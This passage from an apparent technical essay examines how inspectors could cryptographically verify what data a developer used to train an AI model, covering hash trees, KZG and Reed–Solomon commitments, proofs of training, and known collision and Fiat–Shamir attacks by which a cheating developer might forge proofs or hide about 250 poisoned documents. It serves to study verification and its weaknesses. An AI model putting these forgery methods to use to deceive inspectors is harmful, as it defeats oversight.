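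With an encoded copy, the inspector would detect 250 poisoned documents among ten billion if they knew the trigger phrase or could describe the poison in some other way that a shallow circuit can test. If nobody has described the backdoor, the inspector has to read documents, and a random sample of any practical size will probably contain none of the 250.

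## The view that a hash tree or polynomial commitment is enough

Sealed disks and secret fingerprints both require an inspector, or an inspector's device, to handle the developer's data at some point. Many cryptographers would drop that requirement. The developer would keep the data, publish a short commitment to it before training starts, and later prove statements about the committed data. By the counting argument, a commitment this short cannot bind an unbounded prover, so the inspector has to assume that the developer cannot break it. In return, the inspector's work shrinks from hours to seconds.

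### Building a hash tree

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a string of any length into 32 bytes. A hash tree applies it repeatedly, so the developer can later open one part of the dataset without showing the rest.

1. Cut the dataset into blocks of 1,024 bytes. There are about 977 billion of them, and empty blocks bring the number up to 2⁴⁰.
2. Hash each block.
3. Join the hashes in neighbouring pairs and hash each pair, which halves the number of hashes.
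4. Repeat step 3 until a single hash, the root, is left. This takes 40 rounds, so the tree has 40 levels above the block hashes.

The developer publishes the 32-byte root. To open a block, it sends the block and the sibling hash at each of the 40 levels on the block's path to the root, which adds 40 × 32 = 1,280 bytes. The inspector hashes the block, joins the result with the first sibling hash, hashes again, and repeats this up the tree. The final result should equal the root. Opening 4,605 random blocks this way takes about 11 megabytes.

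A small example uses the list (3, 5, 2, 7) and a toy hash that turns two numbers into one, h(a, b) = 10a + b² modulo 97. The developer computes h(3, 5) = 55 and h(2, 7) = 69, and then the root, h(55, 69) = 73. To open the last entry, the developer reveals 7 together with 2 and 55. The inspector computes h(2, 7) = 69 and h(55, 69) = 73, which matches the root.

A cheater who wants to open the last entry as 8 needs a neighbour that gives the same hash. The number 49 works, since h(49, 8) is also 69. This is a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. Every cheat of this kind contains one, because two different openings of a block start from different strings and end at the same root, so two different inputs must collide somewhere on the way up. A hash tree is therefore binding as long as nobody can find collisions in its hash function.

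A processor core with SHA-256 instructions can hash about 1.6 gigabytes per second, so hashing the petabyte would take one core about a week and 64 cores less than three hours. The complete tree takes up 62 terabytes, but the developer can skip storing the lowest levels and recompute them when needed.

An opening can leak information about the neighbouring block, because the first of the 40 hashes is that block's hash. An inspector who guesses the block's contents can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes. To prevent this, the developer adds a few random bytes to each block before hashing it.

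### Why openings do not settle the input check

Neither opening blocks nor looking up random entries can replace GKR's input check. The check uses the value of the input's extension at a random point, and that value is a sum over all the entries.

After the verifier announces the point, the developer could try to prove the sum by building a second hash tree over the running sum after each entry. The verifier could then check a few random steps of the addition. For the example list and the point (10, 20), the running sums are 28, 1, 9 and 51. A developer who needs the final value to be 5 would publish 28, 1, 9 and 5, and only the last step would be wrong. In the petabyte dataset, one random check has a 1 in 1.4 × 10¹⁴ chance of finding that step.

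A polynomial commitment solves this problem. The prover sends a short commitment to a polynomial and can later prove the polynomial's value at any point the verifier chooses. The two main families are hash-based and pairing-based.

### An encoded table under a hash tree

The hash-based family makes every error widespread before hashing anything. The developer writes the list as two rows, (3, 5) and (2, 7), and extends each row along the straight line through its two numbers. This gives (3, 5, 7, 9) and (2, 7, 12, 17), the smallest case of a Reed–Solomon code. The developer then hashes each of the four columns and builds a hash tree over the results. To open the commitment at (10, 20):

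1. The developer combines the two original rows with the weights 1 − 10 and 10, and sends the result, (90, 25).
2. The inspector computes the value at the point from this row: 90 × (1 − 20) + 25 × 20 is 51.
3. The inspector extends (90, 25) along its own line, which gives (90, 25, 57, 89), and picks a random column, say the third. The developer opens that column in the hash tree as 7 and 12. The inspector checks that −9 × 7 + 10 × 12 is 57.

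The prover who needs 5 can send (1, 40), which gives 5 in the second step. Extended, this row becomes (1, 40, 79, 21). Two different lines meet at most once, so a false row disagrees with the real table in at least three of the four columns, and here in all four. A cheater might also hash a table whose rows do not lie on lines. To catch this, the inspector asks for a second combination of the rows, with random weights, and tests it against the same columns. This is called the proximity test because it shows that the table is close to a properly encoded one.

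For the petabyte dataset, the table could have about a million rows of 136 million elements each. With a code that doubles each row's length, checking one random column detects cheating with probability at least 1/4, so checking 300 columns fails to detect it with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻³⁸. The random weights add an error that depends on the field size. The two combined rows and the 300 columns total nearly 5 gigabytes. Schemes that fold the long row repeatedly, as the proofs of proximity do, reduce this to megabytes or less.

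If the encoded table were on sealed disks, this test would be sound against an unbounded prover. The hash tree replaces the disks and is the only part of the scheme that needs an assumption.

### A fingerprint at a point that nobody knows

Pairing-based polynomial commitments go back to a scheme by Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, known as KZG. It works in a group, a set whose elements one can multiply together. Anyone can raise a fixed element g to a known power, but recovering the exponent a from gᵃ is infeasible as far as anyone knows. A pairing lets anyone multiply two hidden exponents, but only once, and compare the results.

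For the example list, one party draws a secret point, say (6, 8), which gives the four entries the weights 35, 57, 55 and 48. The party publishes g raised to each of these weights and destroys the point. The developer raises each published element to the matching entry of the list and multiplies the results to get g⁶⁰, whose exponent is the value of the extension at (6, 8). The commitment is therefore a secret fingerprint like the one a reading verifier keeps, except that the developer computes it without being able to see the point or the exponent.

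To open the commitment at (10, 20) as 51, the developer uses an identity that holds for all x₁ and x₂ modulo 97:

f(x₁, x₂) − 51 = (x₁ − 10) · (3x₂ − 1) + (x₂ − 20) · 32

At the secret point, the two factors on the right, 3x₂ − 1 and 32, equal 23 and 32. The developer computes g²³ and g³² from the published elements and sends them. The verifier uses the pairing to check, in the exponents, that (6 − 10) × 23 + (8 − 20) × 32 equals 60 − 51. Both sides are 9. If the claimed value were wrong, no polynomials would satisfy the identity, and the developer would have to make the two sides agree at a point it doesn't know. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) gives the original scheme for polynomials in one variable, which needs only one such factor.

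Whoever chose the secret point can forge any opening with ordinary computing power. Rival states can generate the point together so that they don't have to trust each other with it. Each state multiplies its own random numbers into the published elements, and the point stays unknown as long as at least one state keeps its numbers secret.

Committing to a whole petabyte at once would require 1.5 petabytes of published setup elements, because each group element takes about 48 bytes and the matching field holds 31 bytes of data per element. The developer can instead commit to about 30,000 pieces separately, which requires 1.4 megabytes of commitments and a setup of about 52 gigabytes. Anyone can combine the commitments with the appropriate weights, and one opening of about 1.5 kilobytes then covers the entire dataset.

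### From a proof to an argument

With a polynomial commitment, the two parties run GKR as before, but the developer opens the commitment at the final point, so the verifier doesn't have to evaluate the extension itself.

*zkLLMPoT* contains both versions of the input check. It proves that a committed language model achieves a certain score on text that the auditor picks after the commitment, but it does not prove training. The protocol reduces the claim about the score layer by layer to claims about the model's weights, the intermediate values and the auditor's text. The auditor has the text and evaluates the claim about it directly, so even an unbounded prover could not cheat on the text. The weights are secret, so the auditor accepts openings of the commitment instead, and an unbounded prover could cheat on those.

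The same division applies to a training claim. If the verifier accepts a false output, then either a false claim became a true one in one of the GKR layers, or the developer opened the commitment to a value that the committed data do not have. The first has the same small probability as before, whatever the developer's computing power, but only the hardness assumption rules out the second.

The earlier example, in which a prover with no data needed f(10, 20) to be 5 instead of 51, shows how the second event happens. Suppose the prover has committed to the real list with g⁶⁰. If it is unbounded, it can recover the secret coordinate 8 from the published elements. It then sends g¹² in place of g³², and the verifier's check, (6 − 10) × 23 + (8 − 20) × 12 = 60 − 5, holds modulo 97. Recovering the coordinate is the only difficult step, and every forgery after that is quick and needs no substitute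 dataset.

With the hash-based commitment, the unbounded prover waits until the verifier names its columns, then searches for false columns that fit the false row and still hash to the published root. An ordinary developer has no practical way to find such columns if the hash function is sound.

Many of these systems also remove the interaction between the developer and the verifier. The developer computes each "random" challenge by hashing all the messages so far, then sends everything as one file. Unlike an interactive transcript, this file convinces anyone who checks it, so fifty treaty members could verify one proof. But the developer can now privately try different first messages until the hash produces challenges that let a false proof pass, and only its limited computing power keeps it from succeeding.

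### What the inspector and the developer gain

The main reason to accept these assumptions is that the verifier has little to do. The proofs of training described below take a fraction of a second to check, while reading a petabyte takes about a day. The inspector needs no device in the developer's building, and one commitment supports any number of later proofs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of verifiable computing among the tools that can make AI systems trustworthy, on the condition that forgery is negligibly likely only "under standard cryptographic assumptions".

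GKR on its own leaks information, because its messages depend on the data. In the honest run of the earlier example, the first message was 15 − x, from which the verifier can work out that the middle layer held 15 and 14. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) notes that sum-check is not zero-knowledge by itself and that a commitment scheme can prevent the leak. A developer can then prove a statement about its training data without showing a rival any of that data.

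### Proofs of training so far

Garg, Goel and colleagues published an early practical proof of training in 2023. It covers logistic regression, a model with one weight for each input feature. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), it does not leak the client's data and needs no trusted auditor. *zkDL* (2023) reported proving one training update of an eight-layer neural network with 10 million parameters, on a batch of 64 examples, in less than a second. Its prover is written for graphics processors and exploits the repeated structure across layers, examples and training steps.

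*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, the system closest to the scheme in the last sections. For each training step, the developer commits to the new weights and gives a GKR-style proof, with polynomial commitments, that they follow from the old ones and a batch of committed data. Each proof also confirms that the previous step's proof was valid, so a single proof covers the run up to that point. That proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset. But for a version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 10 million parameters, proving one step on 16 images takes 15 minutes. One pass over CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images, would take 3,125 steps and more than a month of proving. If proving time grew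 only in proportion to the number of parameters, a single step for a model with 405 billion would take more than a year.

Later systems need less computation because they prove less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* covers LoRA, which leaves a finished model's weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The system uses hash trees to commit to the data sources, their licences and limits on how much of each source a run may use. It proves each step in 16.8 to 31.2 seconds at 2,048 tokens, on instruction data in one or two languages, and combines the step proofs into a final proof of about 4 to 6 megabytes.

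Namazi and colleagues do not prove the training steps. In ZKPROV, an authority signs information about an approved dataset, and the prover ties the model's parameters and its answer to that dataset. They report proofs for language models in under a second and define soundness only against provers that run in polynomial time. They say their method gives statistical assurance that the model was exposed to the claimed data. But without a proof of the training steps, the inspector has no proof that the developer used only those data, and a state could add others.

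*ZKBoost* proves complete training runs for XGBoost, a method that builds a sequence of small decision trees, usually from tables of records. It was tested on three public datasets, covering breast cancer, credit default and forest cover. For random forests, a simpler kind of model, its method is three to six times faster than Sparrow, the closest earlier system. It saves time by checking the finished trees from the leaves upwards instead of repeating the training inside the proof.

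*ZKBoost* also describes a flaw in earlier systems that is unrelated to hash functions. Proofs use arithmetic modulo a fixed number, such as a prime, and a cheating developer can choose intermediate values that wrap around this modulus, so that a model that training never produced can pass the checks. Proving that every value lies in its proper range prevents this. An inspector who accepts an argument therefore relies on both the commitment and the circuit that describes the training.

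The figures in the table come from the developers of each system, who used different hardware, so they indicate only orders of magnitude.

| System | What the developer proves | Size of the test | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training update | 10 million parameters, 64 examples | Under 1 second | – |
| Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Every step of training | 10 million parameters, 16 images per step | 15 minutes per step | 0.13 seconds |
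| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Every LoRA update | 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds per step | Under 0.2 seconds |
| ZKPROV, by Namazi and colleagues | A link between an answer, a model and a signed dataset | Language models | Under 1 second | – |
| *zkLLMPoT* | A score on the auditor's text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations | Under 0.5 seconds |

None of these systems comes near a proof that a large language model resulted from pretraining on a given dataset.

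### Spot checks on a frontier training run

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed to reach that scale by checking random parts of the run. They designed the system for pretraining a dense model, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, and calculated costs for Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. The design works like this:

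1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers a private description of the training procedure, the root of the dataset's hash tree and the root of the starting weights.
2. The inspector names random positions in the dataset. The developer runs one training step on those examples and proves that the examples belong to the committed dataset and that the step followed the committed procedure.
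3. During the run, the developer hashes six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step and links the results in a chain of hashes. It also stores recent copies of the weights, at about 810 gigabytes per copy.
4. Network taps, devices that the inspector installs on the cables between the servers, hash the traffic that passes. The inspector can then compare the traffic with the developer's hashes.
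5. After a stretch of the chain is final, the inspector reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and entries to check. The developer reruns the chosen computations and proves that the results match the published hashes and the recorded traffic.

The order in steps 3 and 5 matters because a developer who knew the seed in advance could cheat in the places the seed doesn't select for checking. Without the taps, every hash would come from the developer, who could publish consistent records of a computation that never took place.

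The design doesn't need GKR's input check, because the inspector never asks for the value of the data's extension. The developer opens only the examples that the chosen steps used, as it would with the sealed copy in the last section. A seed in the committed procedure determines the order of the data, so the inspector can tell which entries belong in a given step. If the developer secretly trains on twice as much data as it committed to, half of the steps use data from outside the tree, and seven random checks find one with 99% probability. If it trains on only 10% more data, the inspector needs 49 checks for the same probability.

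The proofs also cover the processors' actual floating-point arithmetic rather than a fixed-point version. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and express the rounding rules as equations in a finite field. They estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations. Doing this for every operation would take too much computation, so the inspector checks 4,605 random entries of each matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, this check will almost certainly find an error.

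### What the estimate of 2–10% includes

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the checks would add 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. They have not built the system, and they measured only one part of the added cost.

That part is determinism, which accounts for 1.6–8.2%. Rerunning a step has to reproduce the published hashes bit for bit, so the processors must add numbers in a fixed order, which slows them down. The researchers measured this slowdown on a model with 7 billion parameters on eight processors, and found that it grew with the length of the text sequences. They expect the same percentages for a model almost sixty times larger on thousands of processors. Large runs also split each layer across the chips within a server, and the existing deterministic methods for combining those results lose 64–89% of the bandwidth. The researchers think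 this would have little effect on the total, but they have not tested it.

The 0.5–1.5% overhead for hashing is a target for software that does not exist yet, and a simpler version has an overhead of 1.6–3.3%. The estimated overhead for storing weights is below 0.1%.

The cost of the proofs is an estimate too. It assumes one processor can handle a million equations per second, which they describe as possibly optimistic. Proving one full training step, even with sampled entries, would then take 1,024 processors about seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps of a run would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times the cost of the training. They therefore propose proving 10 full steps and running about 10,600 smaller checks, for about $326,000.

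They expect a working prototype within about 36 months and list 13 open problems. Nobody has built an open, auditable tap that can hash traffic at 400 gigabits per second. The software that moves data between processors also lacks a fixed format, which an inspector would need to match the traffic to the developer's hashes. The taps miss everything that moves within a single server. The design would need extensions to cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several data centres.

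### Has anyone proved backpropagation for a million parameters?

The open problem that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider riskiest concerns backpropagation, the part of a training step that works out how to change each weight. They write in their outlook that a zero-knowledge proof of it for a million or more parameters "has never been demonstrated". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Kaizen proved complete training steps, including backpropagation, for 10 million parameters in 2024, and *zkDL* reported the same number a year earlier. In their own survey of earlier work, they credit zkDL with models of tens of millions of parameters and describe VeriLoRA, whose developers proved the backward pass of a LoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model. They don't cite Kaizen.

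In their detailed statement of the problem, they claim only that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Kaizen and zkDL don't contradict this, since both used image-style networks or other simple architectures, with numbers converted for a finite field. VeriLoRA involved a language model but updated only the small added matrices. They cite the paper by Garg and colleagues for existing LoRA proofs, but that paper is about logistic regression.

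Proving a backward pass for millions of weights is possible, so the risk lies in the computation needed when the proof must reproduce every rounding decision of a graphics processor. Nobody knows yet whether that much computation is practical, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that they would have to redesign the protocol if it is not.

### How much cheating gets through

In an appendix, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their proof "formally an argument". Their bound on the probability of successful cheating is a sum of several terms, one of which is the chance that the developer can open a published hash in two ways, multiplied by the number of training steps. This chance is negligible for a developer with ordinary computing power, and the largest term then comes from the sampling. If the developer has unbounded computing power, the chance is close to 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

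If the developer corrupts 1% of the steps and the inspector checks 1,000 at random, the probability that all 1,000 are clean is about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the developer corrupts only one step out of 100,000, the same check finds it about 1% of the time, however strong the hash function is.

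## How far hash functions can be trusted against a state

No state has unlimited computing power, so the unbounded prover of the earlier sections is a worst case. An argument is defined as secure against provers that run in polynomial time, but this definition doesn't specify how much computing power is enough to break a digest fixed at 32 bytes, and a treaty needs that figure. If the only way to find a collision is to hash strings until two results match, the figure is easy to calculate, and for SHA-256 it is out of reach for every state. But there may be faster methods, and one state may know of one that others don't.

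Without a shortcut, finding two inputs with the same hash takes about 2^(n/2) evaluations of a hash function with n output bits, as Leurent and Peyrin explain in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. Cheaters usually want a chosen-prefix collision, in which they pick two different beginnings, such as a harmless text and a forbidden one, and compute endings that give both texts the same hash.

| Hash function | Output | Cost without a shortcut | Published chosen-prefix attack |
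|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 bits | 2^64 | About 2^45 (2009) |
| SHA-1 | 160 bits | 2^80 | 2^63.4, or about $45,000 of rented hardware (2020) |
| SHA-256 | 256 bits | 2^128 | None on the full function |

### What states have known first

In May 2012 security researchers announced they had found Flame, spyware that had infected computers in the Middle East, mostly in Iran. It spread by posing as a Windows security update. Fillinger and Stevens explain how in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One looked harmless, and a Microsoft licensing service signed it. Because the signature covered only the hash, it was also valid for the other certificate, which the makers used to sign software as if it came from Microsoft. A developer could deceive an inspector the same way by publishing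 a hash shared by a harmless dataset and a forbidden one.

Malware analysts were nearly certain that one or more states had built Flame, which relied on an unpublished method of finding MD5 collisions. CWI, Marc Stevens's institute in Amsterdam, said in 2012 that the design required "world-class cryptanalysis" and that work on it may well have begun before June 2009, when his team released its own program for finding such collisions. Fillinger and Stevens later reconstructed the attack and found no sign of superior techniques. Their best fit puts it at 2^49.3 MD5 computations, or about 40,000 processor-core hours, roughly 27 times the work of the published method.

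MD5 had been publicly broken since 2004. The Flame malware worked because Microsoft had overlooked one service that still signed with MD5. Flame is good evidence that states develop attacks in private, but not that a state has broken a hash function everyone else still trusted.

Differential cryptanalysis, the technique behind the attacks on MD5 and SHA-1, tracks how small differences between two inputs spread through a computation. Biham and Shamir introduced it publicly around 1990. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM disclosed that the designers of DES, the American encryption standard of the 1970s, had known the technique in 1974, about sixteen years before it became public, and had kept it quiet after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA).

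The same process happened in public with SHA-1. Researchers found a theoretical attack in 2004, estimated to take 2^69 hash computations, and the US standards agency NIST deprecated the function in 2011. Many companies kept using it, and *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* (2017) says this was largely because they believed nobody could afford to compute an actual collision. The paper's collision took about 6,500 processor-years and 110 graphics-card years. By 2020 Leurent and Peyrin could have produced a similar collision for about $11,000. For their chosen-prefix collision they rented 900 gaming cards for two months and paid $75,000, including some waste. The computation that published attacks needed for a chosen-prefix collision on SHA-1 had fallen about 13,000-fold in seven years.

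Anyone who followed this literature had more than a decade to move away from SHA-1. A treaty can't safely rely on the same warning, because states have sometimes been ahead of academics, as the DES case shows.

### What a secret break would leave behind

Fillinger and Stevens could study Flame's attack because the forged certificate was circulating on the internet. Stevens's detection program needed only that file to guess the matching part of the missing harmless certificate and confirm that the two collided. The rest of the harmless certificate is still lost.

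An inspector could run a collision-detection program on every block the developer opens, but it would help only against kinds of attack that cryptanalysts already understand. Such programs exist for MD5 and SHA-1, but not for a secret attack on SHA-256. A collision found by plain search has no pattern to detect, and a zero-knowledge proof hides the blocks the program would need to examine. Only such patterns would distinguish a cheating developer's messages from an honest one's. Saving the transcript is therefore of limited use, though it would allow a recheck if someone later published the attack method.

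### The margin of SHA-256

A plain search for a SHA-256 collision takes about 2^128 evaluations. All Bitcoin mining machines together compute on the order of 10²¹ hashes per second, and at that rate the search would take about ten billion years.

A quantum computer would need fewer steps. The 1997 algorithm of Brassard, Høyer and Tapp needs about 2^85 evaluations, and theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can do much better without exploiting some weakness in the function. But it also needs a quantum-accessible memory with about 2^85 entries. A 2017 version by Chailloux, Naya-Plasencia and Schrottenloher avoids this memory but takes about 2^102 steps. Neither could plausibly run on any machine that engineers have proposed to build.

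Cryptanalysts measure progress towards a shortcut by attacking versions of SHA-256 with fewer than its 64 steps. The record stood at 31 steps from 2013 until recently. *New Records in Collision Attacks on SHA-2* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2024) used automated solvers to search for useful patterns of differences. Its attack on 31 steps took about 2^49.8 operations but needed 2^48 units of memory. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* removed the memory requirement and produced a collision in 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads.

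Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) then explained why the record had stood for so long. Going beyond 31 steps required new local collisions, which are differences that cancel out within a few steps, and researchers had been building these by hand. Their improved search reached 37 steps. Cryptanalysts have since attacked 38 steps with an estimated complexity of 2^104.3, and reduced the complexity for 36 steps to 2^58.1, which is within reach of a large computing cluster. As recently as this year, *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put the practical limit at 31 steps.

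Attacks have progressed quickly, reaching seven more steps in about two years after a decade without any gain. However, the computation they need rises steeply with each step. It grew by a factor of about 2^46 between 36 and 38 steps, and another increase of that size would make an attack slower than a plain search. The full function has 26 further steps, so a state that could break it would need a different kind of attack rather than a better version of the published ones.

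Rival states also have reason to doubt SHA-256 because the NSA designed it. As a precaution, they can hash the data with two functions of unrelated design, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, whose European designers won a public competition. A cheater would then need two datasets that collide under both, so the pair is at least as strong as the better function, but not much stronger. Leurent and Peyrin estimate that a collision for MD5 and SHA-1 together would cost $720,000, sixteen times the cost for SHA-1 alone. Hashing a petabyte with the second function would take one processor core only a few more weeks.

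### Preparing a collision before the commitment

A cheater who looks for a collision before committing can choose both inputs. Once the digest is public, the cheater must find a different input that matches it. This second-preimage search is far harder, taking about 2^256 evaluations of SHA-256 for a single target. A hash tree over a petabyte contains about 2^41 hashes, any of which could serve as a target, which reduces the work to about 2^215 evaluations. Even for MD5, the best published method takes about 2^123 steps, so a developer who committed honestly under MD5 could not feasibly substitute different data later.

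MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 process a string block by block and carry a short running value forward. Once two strings of equal length reach the same running value, adding the same text to both keeps their hashes equal. If the developer hashed the whole dataset as one long string with SHA-1, the cheater could use a forbidden petabyte and a harmless petabyte as the two prefixes of one $45,000 collision, and then swap one for the other without changing the hash.

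In a hash tree, the known attack would have to work block by block, because it needs up to 640 bytes of random-looking filler. That fits into a 1,024-byte data block but not into the upper levels of the tree, where the inputs are pairs of short hashes. Swapping 1% of the petabyte would take almost ten billion collisions. Even the 250 poisoned documents from the sampling example fill about 24,400 blocks, and producing collisions for them would cost at least $1.1 billion. The filler would also look odd in text, though not in images, and Leurent and Peyrin used the JPEG format to construct their own colliding keys. These costs apply to the published method. A plain search with 2^80 evaluations could still target the root and swap everything at once.

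The inspector can shorten the cheater's preparation time with a hash key, a random string that the developer must include in every hash. If the inspector reveals the key on the day the developer commits, collisions found in earlier years are useless. Hashing a petabyte takes a few hours, so the inspector can allow little time between revealing the key and the commitment. The key has to come at the start of each input, because two strings that already collide still collide when the same text is added to the end of both. Several inspecting states can each contribute part of the key.

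Keys also fill a gap in the theory. Any fixed hash function has collisions, so a short program that prints one exists, even if nobody knows it. Theorists therefore define collision resistance for a family of functions, from which a random key selects one.

A key helps only if the attack is slow. The SHA-1 computation took about 54,000 card-days, so a developer with 54,000 such cards could finish within about a day of learning the key. Large AI companies have far more computing power than that. But if a state had a shortcut for SHA-256 that took its machines five years, revealing the key on the morning the data is hashed would leave it too little time to use the shortcut.

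The commitment has to stay binding until its final opening, which may be many years later if the model stays in use. After the commitment, a keyed hash tree needs less from its hash function, because a cheater then has to find a second preimage. If the hash function starts to look weak, the developer can commit again under a newer one and prove that both roots cover the same data, as long as it does so before the old function fails.

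### Hash functions designed for proofs

SHA-256 mixes its input with operations on single bits, which take many equations to express in a finite field. Poseidon, introduced in 2019, uses field additions and multiplications directly. In the system Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose for frontier training runs, checking a 30-level path in a Poseidon tree takes about 1,500 equations, while a single SHA-256 step of such a path takes about 7,500. They use Poseidon for the training data and intermediate values, and SHA-256 for the network traffic.

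Poseidon's simple algebra also lets attackers express a collision or preimage as a solution to a system of polynomial equations, and each round raises their degree. Poseidon's designers chose the number of rounds so that the best known methods for solving the equations would be too slow. The Ethereum Foundation has offered rewards for breaking versions with fewer rounds, and researchers have claimed some of them. In 2025 Sanso and Vitto found a faster way to compute roots in the fields that these versions use. The same year Grassi, Koschatko and Rechberger reported that the original security analysis underestimates the rounds needed in some configurations and overestimates them in others.

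None of these attacks reached the full function at its usual settings, but confidence in Poseidon rests on a few years of work by a small community. SHA-256 has been studied for more than twenty years, with much more at stake, so a state's cryptanalysts would probably try Poseidon first.

Avoiding Poseidon might not make the proof much larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the Poseidon paths at less than 0.1% of their proof's equations. SHA-256 paths would need about 150 times as many equations, which would add at most 15% to the proof. The proof system would still use some hash function internally, and the developer would have to hash its intermediate values with SHA-256 during training.

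### Pairings and quantum computers

Shor's 1994 algorithm efficiently recovers hidden exponents on a large quantum computer. Running it on the published setup of a pairing-based commitment would reveal the secret point and make forgery easy.

No known quantum computer is large enough, but estimates of the size needed are falling. In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå calculated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key, a related problem, would take 20 million imperfect qubits. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to fewer than a million, running for less than a week. Estimates of the difficulty for ordinary computers have fallen too. After improved attacks were published in 2016, cryptographers lowered the estimated security of BN254, a popular curve for pairings, from 128 bits to about 100.

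This assumption is also weaker than collision resistance because a cheater can attack the setup at any time before the last opening, without having prepared a collision before the commitment. One success breaks every later proof that uses the same setup. A commitment made in 2026 and opened in 2040 therefore relies on nobody having such a machine in 2040. Openings from earlier years remain good evidence if the inspector has a dated record of them. Hash trees are the safer choice for long-lived commitments.

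### Conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes

The encoded table in the last section relies on a fact about codes as well as on a hash function. If many rows are far from being properly encoded, a random combination of them should also be far, so a modest number of column checks will find the error. The number of columns to check depends on what distance counts as far.

With that table's 25% chance of detection per column, the inspector needs 309 columns to reduce the error to 2^−128. In 2020, Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues proved that the chance is about 29%, which lowers the number to 256. They also conjectured that it is almost 50%, which would require only 128 columns. Many deployed systems used conjectures of this kind to shorten their proofs.

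In November 2025 several groups, including some of the same researchers, showed that the strongest versions are false. The counterexamples didn't provide a practical way to forge proofs, and weaker conjectures that stop somewhat short of 50% are still open. But a system that checks 128 columns has a proven error of about 2^−64, not 2^−128.

This matters less to a treaty than the other assumptions do, because it isn't about computing power and the inspector can avoid relying on it by checking more columns. For the petabyte table, checking 309 columns instead of 128 adds about 1.5 gigabytes to the proof. The mistake is still instructive because specialists believed the conjecture for years and built products on it.

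### Challenges computed by hashing

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes of the messages so far. Its usual security proof models the hash function as completely random. No real hash function is completely random, and Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that such ideal models can make schemes look secure when they are totally insecure in practice. Theorists had known of examples for two decades, but those protocols were designed to fail.

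Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, attacked a standard one, GKR combined with a polynomial commitment. For any choice of hash function, they construct a circuit and an accepted proof of a false statement about it. The circuit predicts the challenge:

1. The circuit takes a secret input that is supposed to be a digest of the circuit itself. This avoids the circularity of a circuit that contains its own description.
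2. It computes the commitment to that input, and then the hash that the verifier will use as its first challenge. Call the result γ.
3. It outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1). These two numbers always differ, so the output is never (0, 0).
4. The cheater claims that the output is (0, 0).

Suppose we work modulo 97 and the hash is 35. The true output is (35, 34), and its extension at a point x is 35 − x. The verifier's challenge is also 35, because both sides computed the same hash, so the true extension is 0 at that point. The extension of the claimed output (0, 0) is 0 everywhere. Because the two extensions agree at the challenge, the cheater has only a true claim left to prove after the first step and can follow the protocol honestly from then on. In the interactive version, the verifier would draw its point at random and pick 35 with a probability of only 1/97.

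A second attack, by Khovratovich and colleagues, is more worrying for an inspector. It turns almost any circuit into one that computes the same function but contains a backdoor, which lets the attacker prove a chosen false output. An inspector therefore can't establish that proofs about a training circuit are sound just by confirming that the circuit gives correct results.

Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the result exciting in theory but expects no practical consequences, because the situations are "still highly contrived". That view is reasonable for systems whose users all want them to work, but in an inspection the developer may have written the circuit and has a motive to contrive one. The company Polyhedra, whose proof software used this kind of protocol, added countermeasures after the researchers told it about the result.

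The main countermeasure is to restrict circuits to a depth too small to compute the hash function, which doesn't suit the billion-layer training run because it is deep enough to compute any hash. Committing to intermediate values seems to help. The attack doesn't carry over directly to proof systems that commit to every step of the computation, including the kind Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to use, but Khovratovich and colleagues say they don't know whether such protocols are secure. The inspector could also choose the hash function's key after the developer has fixed both the circuit and the data, since the published attacks require the cheater to know the function while choosing one or the other.

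Even without any flaw to exploit, a cheater can also attack Fiat–Shamir by trying messages in private until one works. In the field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, each attempt at a sum-check round succeeds with a probability of up to 2^−60. A modern graphics card computes roughly 20 billion SHA-256 hashes per second, so a thousand cards could make 2^60 attempts in less than a day. The remedy is to draw challenges from a much larger field, such as the one with 2¹²⁷ − 1 elements, where the same search takes about 2^126 attempts.

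The inspector can avoid both problems by sending truly random numbers. The billion-layer run would then need the 12 days of exchanges again, separately for each state that doubts the claim.

### Cheaper ways to cheat

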